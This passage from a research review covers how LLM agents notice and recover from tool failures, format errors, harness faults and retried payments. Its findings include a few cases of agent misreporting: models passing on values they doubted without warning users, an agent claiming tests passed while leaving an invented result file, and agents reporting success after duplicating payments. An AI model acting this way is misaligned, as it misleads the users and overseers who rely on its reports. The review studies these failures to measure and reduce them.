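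In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) list detecting a failure, finding its source and planning a recovery as separate challenges. They gave five models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which changed the right answer's sign, size or one of its digits. The models often copied the wrong number, even on problems they could solve without a calculator. GPT-3.5, answering without step-by-step reasoning, got 23% of the problems right, and a short warning that the tool might be wrong raised this to 53%. In another test, GPT-3.5 only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. Half of the outputs were correct, and it judged 79% of all the outputs correctly, so it must have rejected at least 58% of the wrong ones. It could evidently recognise many errors that it would have copied into an answer.

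### Kraishan's experiment

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing, replanning and recovery separately in longer tasks. The experiment, published in October 2026, used 24 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. Each run had either no fault or one of these four:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A timeout error | Explicit |
| Missing tool | A message that the tool is unavailable | Explicit |
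| Renamed parameter | An error about an unknown argument | Explicit |
| Corrupted value | A plausible result with, for example, a number 20% to 60% too high or too low | Silent |

The fault occurred once per run, usually early, with a median at the third step. A corrupted value changed what the agent read but not the data inside the service. The prompt included an instruction to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly. Each run ended after at most 15 tool calls.

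Kraishan tested six models in three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted every task twice in each of the five conditions, for 240 runs per model. The Claude pair then repeated all its runs with an extra instruction, for a total of 1,920 runs. Kraishan excluded 226 of these because the agent never made a call that triggered the fault.

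The main measures are:

- Noticing: a model judge reads one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, and decides whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The judge doesn't know whether there was a fault.
- Replanning: the agent's next action uses a different tool or different arguments from the call that met the fault.
- Recovery: at the end of the run, every public field of the environment state matches a fault-free run by the same model on the same task.

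The replanning measure is a poor guide to whether an agent adapted. Repeating a call is often the right response to a timeout, but it doesn't count as replanning. Going on to the next step after a wrong value does count, even if the agent didn't notice the error.

### Comparing each model with itself

Kraishan judges recovery by comparing the final state of a faulted run with that of the same model's fault-free run. Suppose a weak model always leaves Hill out of the saved table. If the evaluator instead compared its final state with the correct table, every faulted run would look like a failed recovery, even when the fault did no harm. The drawback of Kraishan's method is that a run can count as a recovery when the model makes the same mistake with and without the fault.

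*UndoBench* deals with weak models differently, by counting only the pairs of runs in which the fault-free run succeeded:

recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeed / pairs in which the fault-free run succeeds.

In its main experiment, with two small Llama models, the fault-free run succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 pairs. Both runs succeeded in 1,124 of those, which is the 46.7% already mentioned. Dividing by all 2,880 pairs would give 39.0%, but it would count the 474 pairs in which the model failed without a fault as failures caused by the fault.

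A model can also do the same task differently each time. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking and 41.7% for three of the other models. If a fault had no effect at all, about 63% of the faulted runs would therefore count as recovered. These are the results for each condition:

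| Condition | Noticed a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

### How often agents noticed

Agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit failures and 58.8% of the silent ones. The three explicit faults call for different responses, yet agents noticed them almost equally often, so they were probably reacting to the error message itself.

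Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free runs, even though the call in question had succeeded. The 58.8% must therefore include some reports that had nothing to do with the corrupted value. If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8% of runs whatever the tool returned, the corrupted value prompted a report in

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44%

of the remaining runs. The same calculation gives 88% for explicit failures. Both figures are approximate, because the judge examined fault-free runs at their midpoint, whereas most faults came earlier.

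To check the judge, Kraishan labelled 100 runs by hand. The judge had also labelled 92 of these, and the two agreed on 85.9% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69. Agreement was much lower (0.47) when the labels also separated agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that explained it away, so Kraishan drew no conclusions from that distinction. Random labelling errors would make explicit and silent failures look more alike, so they can't explain the 32-point gap. But an agent that suspects a value and checks it without saying so counts as not noticing, so the true rate of noticing silent failures may be higher.

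### Reasoning models

Kraishan compared the reasoning model in each pair with its ordinary counterpart on the same tasks and faults:

| Family | Noticed, ordinary → reasoning | Replanned, ordinary → reasoning | Recovered, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 88.2% → 82.0% | 70.8% → 75.2% | 68.3% → 66.5% |
| DeepSeek | 82.5% → 78.6% | 65.9% → 74.6% | 42.1% → 38.9% |
| Qwen | 84.0% → 67.5% | 74.8% → 92.6% | 46.6% → 44.2% |

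Across all 450 matched pairs of runs, the reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, which is within the margin of error. Much of this pattern comes from Qwen, the only family with a clear difference in replanning.

Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps a model think of another action more than it helps it check a value. But an agent that overlooks a wrong value and carries on scores low on noticing and high on replanning, so this one habit could produce both differences. A reasoning model may also check values in its reasoning and mention less of that checking in its reply.

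Other evidence suggests that reasoning helps. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models wrong values from a web search, another model's summaries or a calculator that ran code. They then checked whether the wrong value appeared in the final answer. Both sizes of Qwen3 they tested used plausible wrong values less often with reasoning, whichever tool supplied them. For the larger size, the rate fell from 37.9% to 19.2% on calculations and from 75.7% to 57.7% on searches. This measure doesn't depend on what the agent says about the tool, so Kraishan's result is weak evidence that reasoning makes agents more trusting.

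### What the faults did to the final state

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. The tool always came from the task's reference solution, so agents may have been unable to reach the same state without it. Kraishan calls this the one fault that no retry can undo, but also writes that calls after the fault behave normally. So it is unclear how long the tool stayed missing, and whether the low rate reflects poor replanning or tasks that had become impossible.

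Corrupted values hardly changed the final state, even though agents missed 41% of them. Suppose an agent correctly saves Airport's mean as 17, then reads the file back and receives 22. If it reports 22 to the office, the run still counts as recovered because the file contains 17. The run would not count as recovered if the agent copied 22 into another file, because the final state would then be wrong. The recovery rate therefore misses errors that the agent reads and reports but doesn't save. *SecondChance* covers more of what matters to the office by separately scoring whether the agent corrected the error, left protected data alone, told the user and finished the task.

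Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs in which they noticed a problem and in 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Pooling the faults hides any benefit of noticing, because corrupted values were the hardest fault to notice but among the least likely to alter the final state. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After adjustment for differences between models, they were 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

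### Using a value despite doubting it

An agent may notice that a value is wrong and still use it. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen3 models in runs where the final answer contained a wrong result from the calculator. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and contained the correct value in 73%. For the larger model, the figures were 96% and 64%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that used a wrong search result or calculation included a warning to the user about it.

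Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of this, because the models used the calculator's wrong result 33.5% of the time on average even on arithmetic problems they usually solved without a tool. The behaviour isn't limited to small models either. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each used a plausible wrong search result about half the time.

Asking agents to check their results has had mixed effects. Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6% of silent failures with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Yang and colleagues told agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, which reduced the use of wrong calculations from 40.2% to 30.4% and of wrong search results from 75.4% to 70.0%.

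### Notes from the harness

If agents fail mainly because they don't notice a problem, pointing it out should help a great deal. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, August 2026) tested this with a program that checks every tool result. The program learns rules from fault-free runs of other tasks, for example that a price is always positive or that the flight number in a result matches the one in the request. When a result breaks a rule, the harness adds a note to the result that names the rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover. The agent can ignore the note.

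Four DeepSeek and Qwen models attempted 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks, all with silent failures. The notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, improved from 6% to 25%. The prompt already warned every agent that tools might return unexpected data, so the notes added something beyond that general warning.

It would be easy to conclude that detection had been the main obstacle, but the list of tools seems to have mattered more than the warning. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the list separately with two DeepSeek models on 57 tasks each, attaching a general warning to every tool result:

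| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 29 of 114 |
| Warning without the list of tools | 30 of 114 |
| Warning with the list of tools | 43 of 114 |

Because this warning came with good and bad results alike, the agent couldn't use it to identify the wrong one. The test therefore doesn't show whether a warning on only the wrong result would help without the list. In two other tests, agents kept the list and the warning varied. In one, they completed 33 of 114 tasks when the warning came with the suspicious result and 32 when it came with a later, normal one. In the other, they completed 40 when the warning named the violated property and 43 when it only said that the result might be unreliable. These tests could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points, so precise warnings may still have a modest benefit.

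The notes also suggest what to do next, so the rise to 28.1% doesn't measure the effect of poor noticing alone. Most of the difficulty remained even with the notes. The agents still failed 72% of the runs, whereas the two DeepSeek models completed 65% of a separate set of fault-free tasks. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the program missing silent failures, since it caught only about 80% of them in an earlier check on tasks of this difficulty.

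How much the notes help also depends on how much damage the fault does. In a simulated shop from τ-bench, when an order had an impossible status, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 12% of tasks without the notes and 40% with them. When a payment didn't match the prices of the items, it completed 70% with or without them. Most runs already succeeded despite that fault, so there was less for the notes to improve.

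### Permission to give no answer

When an agent has no other way to get the answer, a warning helps only if the agent stops. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied agents that had to count the records matching several conditions. In one type of failure, the service silently ignored a condition and kept returning the same wrong count when the agent repeated the query.

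No rule about a single result can catch such an error, because the count looks normal, so the harness sends extra queries. Suppose the agent asks on how many of the three days Airport was warmer than 15 degrees. With readings of 15, 17 and 19, the answer is 2. The harness then asks on how many days Airport was not warmer than 15 degrees. The answer should be 1, since the two counts must add up to 3. If the service ignores the condition, it answers 3 both times, and the counts add up to 6, which reveals the fault.

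Seven open models usually avoided giving a wrong count only when they had both evidence of the error and permission not to give a count. They gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulted runs without this check and in 70.1% when the harness warned them that a result had failed it. In tests with an earlier version of the check, agents reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning, although their stated confidence was less than half that in fault-free runs. When the warning also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong counts fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. A general instruction to be cautious, without the check, left 73.3% wrong.

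Newer models varied just as much. A warning alone reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong counts from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave slightly more wrong counts with the warning (63.2%) than without any check (59.0%).

The models gave fewer wrong answers without recovering more often. Among the open models, correct counts fell from 16.4% without the check to 5.0% with the warning and permission to stop. An evaluator who scored only correct answers would see this drop but miss the much larger fall in wrong counts.

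### The same wrong value for every agent

In ToolMaze and in Kraishan's experiment, agents choose their own steps, so they meet a fault at different points and with different histories. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) removes this difference by giving every model the same recorded history up to a chosen point, after which the model continues freely. The histories come from runs of nine e-commerce workflows, such as recommending products or coaching people who sell by live stream. At each of the 167 chosen points, a later step depends on an intermediate value. That value is correct in one version, silently wrong in another, and replaced by an explicit failure in a third. Calling the original tool again with the same request returns the correct value, so recovery is always possible.

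In RITE, ten models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when the values were correct, 51% to 56% after explicit failures and 28% to 40% with silent errors. They noticed only 21% to 34% of the silent errors. This range isn't comparable with Kraishan's 58.8%, because in RITE an agent counts as having noticed an error only if it also acts on its suspicion. Agents may also be less suspicious of results inherited from another run than of results they requested themselves.

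Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 succeeded less often after failures even when they didn't have to discover the error. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 76.5% of tasks with correct values, 50.7% after explicit failures and 40.3% with silent errors. Its success rate therefore fell by about 26 points with explicit failures and 36 with silent errors. For GPT-5.5, the drops were 19 and 35 points. Turning silent errors into error messages would thus recover less than half of the loss for either model.

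Many agents noticed a problem but never went back to the tool it came from. Among runs in which the agent noticed a silent error, 65.5% succeeded when the agent called the original tool again, compared with 38.7% when it didn't. Agents may have called the tool again more often in easier cases, which would explain some of the difference.

An agent could recover the correct value and still fail the task. In one run, Qwen3.6-35B had to find the last comment in a live stream and inherited start and end times that were 140 seconds too late. It called the tool again, got the right times and used them to fetch the comments. It then decided for itself that only the first ten minutes of the stream counted, and gave a comment from just over a minute into the stream as the last one. In another run, GLM-5.2 inherited a record that put an article about stocks in the category "cats". It never questioned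 the category and recommended cat food and litter. A single success score counts both runs as failures and doesn't show that only Qwen3.6-35B corrected the error it inherited.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents would recover more often if they were more suspicious by making three models consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors and went back to the source more often, but their success rates rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8 did not succeed more often.

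The RITE success rates are probably too low in absolute terms. In a sample of 100 runs, people judged 89 successful and the model judge only 69. The noticing labels, which came from the trajectories and not from this judge, were more reliable and matched human judgments on 87 runs.

Noticing and success also varied differently with the type of error:

| Silent error | Noticed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
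| Category too broad or too narrow | 9.9% | 14.0% |
| Number in a neighbouring range | 34.2% | 22.4% |
| Similar but wrong product, person or other entity | 25.8% | 50.7% |

Agents noticed wrong numbers most often, but they completed more than twice as many tasks when the error was a similar, incorrect entity as when it was a wrong number. They also noticed errors near the start of a workflow more often (26.4%) than later ones (12.2% or 17.5%), but completed the fewest tasks (30.9%) after early errors, perhaps because more of the remaining work depended on the wrong value.

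## Formatting errors and the wording of error messages

In most of those tests, the tool caused the failure. An agent can also cause one by writing a call that the tool can't accept. Whether it then corrects the call depends partly on the error message it gets back.

### Four kinds of formatting error

On the weather task, a correct request for Airport's readings might contain the arguments {"station": "Airport", "days": 3}. The agent can get the format or content wrong in several ways:

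| Error | Example | What the agent receives next |
|---|---|---|
| The call cannot be parsed | {"station": "Airport", "days": 3 | Usually a parsing error. If the harness mistakes the broken call for an ordinary message, the run ends. |
| An argument has the wrong name | {"location": "Airport", "days": 3} | An error about the unknown argument "location" |
| The call is valid but has a wrong value | {"station": "Hill", "days": 3} | Hill's readings, with no error |
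| The final answer has the wrong format | "Airport was warmest, then Harbour", when the scoring program expects "Airport 17, Harbour 14, Hill 9" | Nothing, because the run is over |

A wrong value may have little to do with formatting. An agent that asks for Hill station instead of Airport may have planned badly or lost track of which station came next. But a value can have the right type and still break a formatting rule in the argument's description, such as "3 June" where the tool requires "2026-06-03". *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (2025) tests 19 kinds of such rules. Checking only the declared types can miss violations of them.

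A badly formatted final answer can make a perfect run score zero. The score therefore depends on how the scoring program finds the answer. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) varies this method, so that the program reads either the first token of a reply or a separate answer line.

### First attempts and corrections

If the harness returns error messages, a success rate combines how often the agent writes a valid call with how often it repairs an invalid one. Let *v* be the share of calls that are valid at the first attempt, and *c* the share of invalid calls that the agent corrects after one error message. The share of calls that end up valid is

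*v* + (1 − *v*)*c*.

An agent with *v* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2 reaches 92%, and so does one with *v* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.8. In a harness that discards broken calls without a message, the first would fall to 90% and the second to 60%.

Correction rates are hard to compare between models, because each model makes different mistakes. A strong model's few errors may be the hardest to correct. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving every model the start of a recorded trajectory that ends in an inserted error. It then scores separately whether the model detects the error, identifies its type and writes a correct call. GPT-4o scored 78.7% for detecting errors, 69.7% for identifying their type and 80.3% for writing the right arguments.

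GPT-4o did much worse with errors that arose in its own runs than with inserted ones, recovering from 28.6% of them on BFCL, 17.4% on API-Bank and 54.4% on T-Eval. One likely reason is that a model's own errors come from tasks that are hard for it, whereas many of the inserted errors came from GPT-4o imitating a careless agent. These models are now old, but the gap is a reason not to use correction rates on inserted errors to predict recovery in ordinary runs.

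*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also gives every model an error at the same point, by replacing the result of its first tool call with a fault such as malformed JSON (a common text format for data) or a message that a parameter is no longer valid. It scores only the model's next turn. Such faults lowered accuracy by about 30% across 21 models. A model gets full credit for retrying with the correct tool and none for giving up, even when the error is a denial of access, which the benchmark treats as temporary. An agent that reports the denial to the user may be doing the right thing.

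### Malformed calls on BFCL

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured how often failures come from malformed output. In August 2026, they published results for three models on 150 single-turn BFCL tasks, each run ten times. They counted output as malformed if the call was unreadable, cut off or missing:

| Model | Malformed outputs in 1,500 runs | Share of all failures |
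|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 130 | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | Under 1% |

Most of the other failures were readable calls with wrong arguments. The 8B model's accuracy was about 71%, compared with 80% to 82% for the other two. Malformed output could account for most of this gap, since the 8B model would have scored about 80% if every malformed output had been a correct call. That 80% is an upper limit, because some of those calls would probably have had wrong arguments.

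The 1,500 runs also provide less evidence than 1,500 independent runs would. The ten repetitions gave almost identical results, so the 130 malformed outputs probably came from about 13 tasks. Each task ended after one turn, so the audit measures only first attempts, not corrections.

BFCL now includes a test of format sensitivity, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, studied a related problem by running the same answers through two scorers. The first required each call to use the labels "name" and "arguments". The second also accepted equivalents such as "function_name" and "parameters", but still rejected a wrong function or a missing argument. If a model correctly chose math.gcd, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but labelled it "function_name",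 only the second scorer accepted the call.

The choice of scorer could reverse the conclusion about whether a prompt improved tool use. A prompt that described the expected format raised Qwen3-4B's strict score by 20.3 points on 300 BFCL tasks, but lowered its score by 9.0 points when the scorer ignored the labels. With the prompt, the model used the right labels more often but chose the right function and arguments less often.

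### Faults in the template and the parser

Some failures that look like the model's formatting errors come from the software around it. Before the model runs, a chat template converts the messages and tool descriptions into the model's input format. A parser then extracts any tool calls from the output. A fault in either can make a capable model look unable to call tools.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how this happened with Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls in 4,000 test requests, and no invalid ones. On vLLM, a program for running open models, Kimi K2 produced only 218 valid calls, for three reasons:

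- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.
- When an earlier message was empty, the template inserted a piece of program data into the prompt.
- The parser expected identifiers such as "functions.search:2". If the model wrote "search:2", the parser discarded the whole call.

After repairs to the template, Kimi K2 made about 1,000 valid tool calls on vLLM, but still made more than 300 invalid ones. Some of these were the model's own mistakes, such as calling a tool that appeared in the history but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents such calls by restricting what the model can generate, which partly explains its perfect record. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a tool the company now offers for checking other companies' servers. Formatting errors can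 also arise outside templates. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that Kimi K3 builds its prompt with a program instead of a text template, but its output still needs a parser.

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found similar faults when they ran the same models on several inference engines (programs that run a model and return its output). Without any injected faults, Llama 3.3 70B passed 82% of ToolMaze runs on their own engine and 24% on another, llama.cpp. Their engine also failed to recognise any of Qwen2.5-7B's calls in 1,734 replies, because the model's template showed an example call in doubled braces and the model copied them.

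A server can also hide a failure from both the agent and the harness. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports that when the company's servers were overloaded, a gateway returned empty replies marked as successful, when it should have returned an error code that signals the client to slow down. As a result, nothing triggered a retry.

An evaluator can find such faults by saving the model's raw output and comparing it with the parsed call, as NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls* recommends. If the raw output contains a valid call that the harness never received, the fault is in the parser. If the raw output is wrong, the evaluator still has to inspect the prompt, because a faulty template can cause the model's mistake.

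### The same guidance in different places

Even when an error reaches the model correctly, its position in the conversation can change how the model responds. Woo and colleagues (November 2026) tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their main tests used three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a temporary fault, stop and tell the user after a permanent one, and, after a correctable mistake, call again with the right value given in the error message.

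For each error, they wrote one sentence of guidance that told the model which of these responses to choose. The results therefore show whether models follow guidance, and not whether they can diagnose an error unaided. They compared five versions of the conversation:

| Version | Failed call and its result | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | None |
| Guidance in the tool message | Kept | After the error text |
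| Note in the request | Removed | In a note added to the user's request |
| New turn with the history | Kept | In a note in a new user turn |
| New turn without the history | Removed | In a note in a new user turn |

The note described the failed call and repeated the error. It had the same wording in all three versions that used it.

In a first study of six models, five rarely repeated the call after a temporary fault when the error appeared in the tool message without guidance. Qwen2.5-7B repeated it in 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. When the error note and guidance were in the user's request, all six repeated the call every time, so they evidently hadn't failed earlier because they were unable to write the call again.

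Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite problem. With the original message, it repeated the call after 98% of temporary faults but stopped after only 2% of permanent ones. It did not stop in any of 60 cases when the note included the instruction "Do not call any tool again", but it stopped in 59 of 60 when the failed call stayed in the history and a new user message followed it.

The next study compared all five versions. With the original message, Llama 3.3 70B stopped after permanent errors in 95% of cases. The rate fell to 2% when Woo and colleagues removed the failed call and put the note in the user's request, and rose to 100% when they kept the call and added a new turn. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding a new turn without the failed call did not help, so it needed both the call and the new turn.

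On average, keeping the failed call and adding a turn worked better than removing the call and rewriting the request, by 3.9 points in a group of seven models with 3 to 35 billion parameters and 5.3 points in a group of six with 27 to 70 billion. Almost all of this advantage came from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Without them, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points. Woo and colleagues also inserted errors into real coding sessions, using one model from each group. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B responded correctly 55.6% of the time when the history was kept and 51.1% when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 57.8% and 45.6%. The sessions had only 30 places to insert an error, so they are limited evidence that the history helps.

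Keeping a failed call in the context can be harmful in very small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After a failed call and its error message entered the context, the probability of choosing that call again from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the text of the call, and little from the error message. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the attempt without a description led to the most repetition, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake.

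Woo and colleagues made a similar measurement on their larger models and found that a failed call usually became less likely after the error, and more likely in only about 12% of cases. Whether it is better to keep failed calls in the history therefore seems to depend on the model. A harness that always deletes them could help one model recover but cause another to keep repeating the same call. An evaluator who compares models in such a harness would count part of this effect as a difference in recovery ability.

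### Effects on whole tasks

Woo and colleagues built the guidance into their inference engine to test whether it also helps on complete tasks. When the engine can detect an error and infer its likely type from the text, it keeps the failed call and adds the guidance in a new turn.

On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, this raised success by 14.2 points for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two larger ones:

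| Models | No fault | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion parameters | 61.0% → 60.0% | 2.7% → 28.3% | 48.3% → 51.0% |
| 32–70 billion parameters | 83.0% → 86.0% | 45.0% → 55.0% | 51.0% → 62.0% |

The tasks came from ToolMaze's simplest level, where no other route exists, so an agent succeeds after a permanent fault by stopping. The gain is evidence of better retrying and stopping, but not of better replanning.

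The engine's rules probably limited the gain, because they assigned the correct guidance to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance to 3.9%, and none to the rest. When the program running the tools supplied guidance based on the exact fault, success was 16.8 points higher for the smaller models and 18.5 points higher for the larger ones, even though this guidance was in the tool message. Accurate information about the fault can therefore matter more than where it appears. Documentation similarly helped agents recover from wrong parameters in Agent-Diff.

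The method had no measurable effect on Kraishan's 24 tasks, with changes of −1.1 and +0.5 points. Missing tools were the only fault that had clearly changed the final state in Kraishan's own experiment. The engine gave no guidance for that fault, so better responses to the others could improve the score only slightly.

Woo and colleagues also ran a small coding test with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. In each of six projects, the agent had to fetch data, write a result file and check it with tests. In one condition, the data service denied every request with an error message stating that a token was required. The agent had no token, so the contents of any result file it wrote had to be invented.

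| Access denied | Reported the problem | Wrote a result file | Average requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original message | 67% | 33% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, original message | 50% | 50% | 3.8 |
| Both models, guidance in a new turn | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

Each model had only six runs with the original message, so the percentages are imprecise. The reporting rate is also too high, because a program counted reports by searching the final messages for keywords. Of the seven runs without guidance that it counted as reports, one claimed that the tests had passed and two left an invented file behind. Checking for the file is therefore more informative than checking whether the agent mentioned an error.

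This test also shows how a harness fault can distort a result. Its first version used folder names containing Korean characters, which broke many of the agents' calls and file paths. In that version, the recovery method appeared to lower success by 67 points when the data service was working. After Woo and colleagues renamed the folders, the difference shrank to 8 points, well within the margin of error.

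### When a retry repeats a payment

The guidance for temporary faults encourages the agent to repeat the call, but Woo and colleagues warn that this can duplicate a payment or another write. Suppose the office asks the agent to buy access to the Airport archive, and the payment request times out. The service may never have received the request, it may have charged the office and lost the confirmation, or it may still be processing the payment. The agent receives the same timeout message in all three cases.

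In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in September 2026 on six simulated services that record every completed action. When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first whether it had gone through. The two weaker models in this comparison duplicated it in 18% of runs.

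Checking whether an action had gone through didn't help when the first request was still in progress. The agent looks for a payment, finds none and pays again, and then the first payment also goes through. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs, with rates from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered one request twice, they duplicated the action in 74% of runs, although the agent saw no error.

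Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of delayed requests unless the delay has a known limit. Until the first payment appears, the agent sees what it would see if the service had never received the request. An agent that eventually pays again when a request is lost will therefore also pay again when the request is slower than expected. Waiting two minutes worked in 99% of runs when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour worked in only 84% of runs.

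A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service detect a repeated request and ignore it. When every service accepted such keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, but some left the key out of the first request or changed it for the retry, which made the second request look new. A low duplicate rate therefore depends partly on the service, just as the validity of a call depends partly on the template and parser.

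In 90% of the runs with a duplicate action, the agent reported that it had completed the task. To catch these failures, the evaluator has to count how many times the service carried out the action, because a refund can make the final balance correct even after a double charge.

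## What can blur the separation: noise, exposure and scoring

A low number of duplicate payments is reassuring only if the agent reached the payment step in most runs. Every recovery score has the same weakness, because an agent can't recover from a fault it never encounters.

### Runs that never meet the fault

Suppose an evaluator shuts down the Airport feed in 100 runs, each on a different version of the weather task. In 80 runs, the agent requests the feed and gets an error, and 28 of these end with a correct report. In the other 20, the agent goes straight to the archive, and 12 of these end with a correct report. The overall success rate is (28 + 12)/100, or 40%, and the recovery rate is 28/80, or 35%.

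The 25-point gap between the 35% and the 60% success rate of the runs that avoided the fault is not a reliable measure of the fault's effect, because the two groups contain different tasks, and those that lead the agent to the archive may be easier. A fairer comparison is with clean runs (runs without the fault) of the same 80 tasks. If the agent completes 56 of the 80 in clean runs, the fault halved its success rate from 70% to 35%. If it completes only 32, the rate fell from 40% to 35%, and most of the failures had another cause.

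Exposure can also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose a second agent requests the feed on only the 40 easiest of those 80 tasks and finishes 20 of them, for a recovery rate of 50%. If the first agent finished 20 of the same 40 tasks and 8 of the harder ones, its recovery rate is 35%, even though the two agents did equally well on the tasks where both encountered the fault.

Scores for successive stages raise a similar problem. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026) reports average memory scores for 14 models: 83.8% for retrieval, 74.0% for a check called the gate, 89.2% for completion among qualifying cases, and 66.1% for all requirements together. The first three multiply to 55%, not 66.1%. The scores have different denominators, so they don't show how many cases drop out at each stage.

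One remedy is to report results with and without the unexposed runs. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) tests whether an agent with outdated information benefits from a refresh delayed by four steps. In 2 of 67 tasks, the agent finished before the refresh. The paper includes these tasks in its overall results but excludes them when comparing the effects of refreshes that took place.

*SecondChance* avoids unequal exposure by starting every agent from the same saved points, each just after an error. The 129 errors come from ordinary runs by ten open models. But each agent usually has to recover from another model's mistake, which it may handle differently from its own. Before testing any agent, the researchers checked whether each error could be fixed. They found a working repair for 57 errors, proved that none existed for 15, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable.

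*UndoBench* counts only pairs with a successful clean run, so the recovery rate is undefined for any task the agent never completes. For example, agents failed all 240 clean runs of one storage task.

Luck in the clean run can also distort the recovery rate. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing any task, its recovery rate among these pairs is 80% even when the fault does no harm. A second clean run gives the right baseline. In Kraishan's experiment, that baseline was the 63.3% agreement between clean runs.

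Even when every run contains an error, the runs with good recovery may differ from the rest in other ways. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 such runs. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. The gap between full recovery and none can't be attributed to recovery alone, because a run with one error is more likely to end in full recovery than a run with five, and it probably has an easier task. Partial recovery requires at least two errors, which may be why those runs did no better than runs with no recovery.

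### Rankings that hide how often recovery works

Some evaluations report only which response to a failure works best, such as retrying or bringing in another agent. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, prove that such results cannot show how often recovery succeeds. Suppose an evaluator tries two responses once each. In one situation they succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and in the other with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1:

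| Outcome | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First response wins | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Second response wins | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% |
| Tie, both succeed | 72% | 2% |
| Tie, both fail | 2% | 72% |

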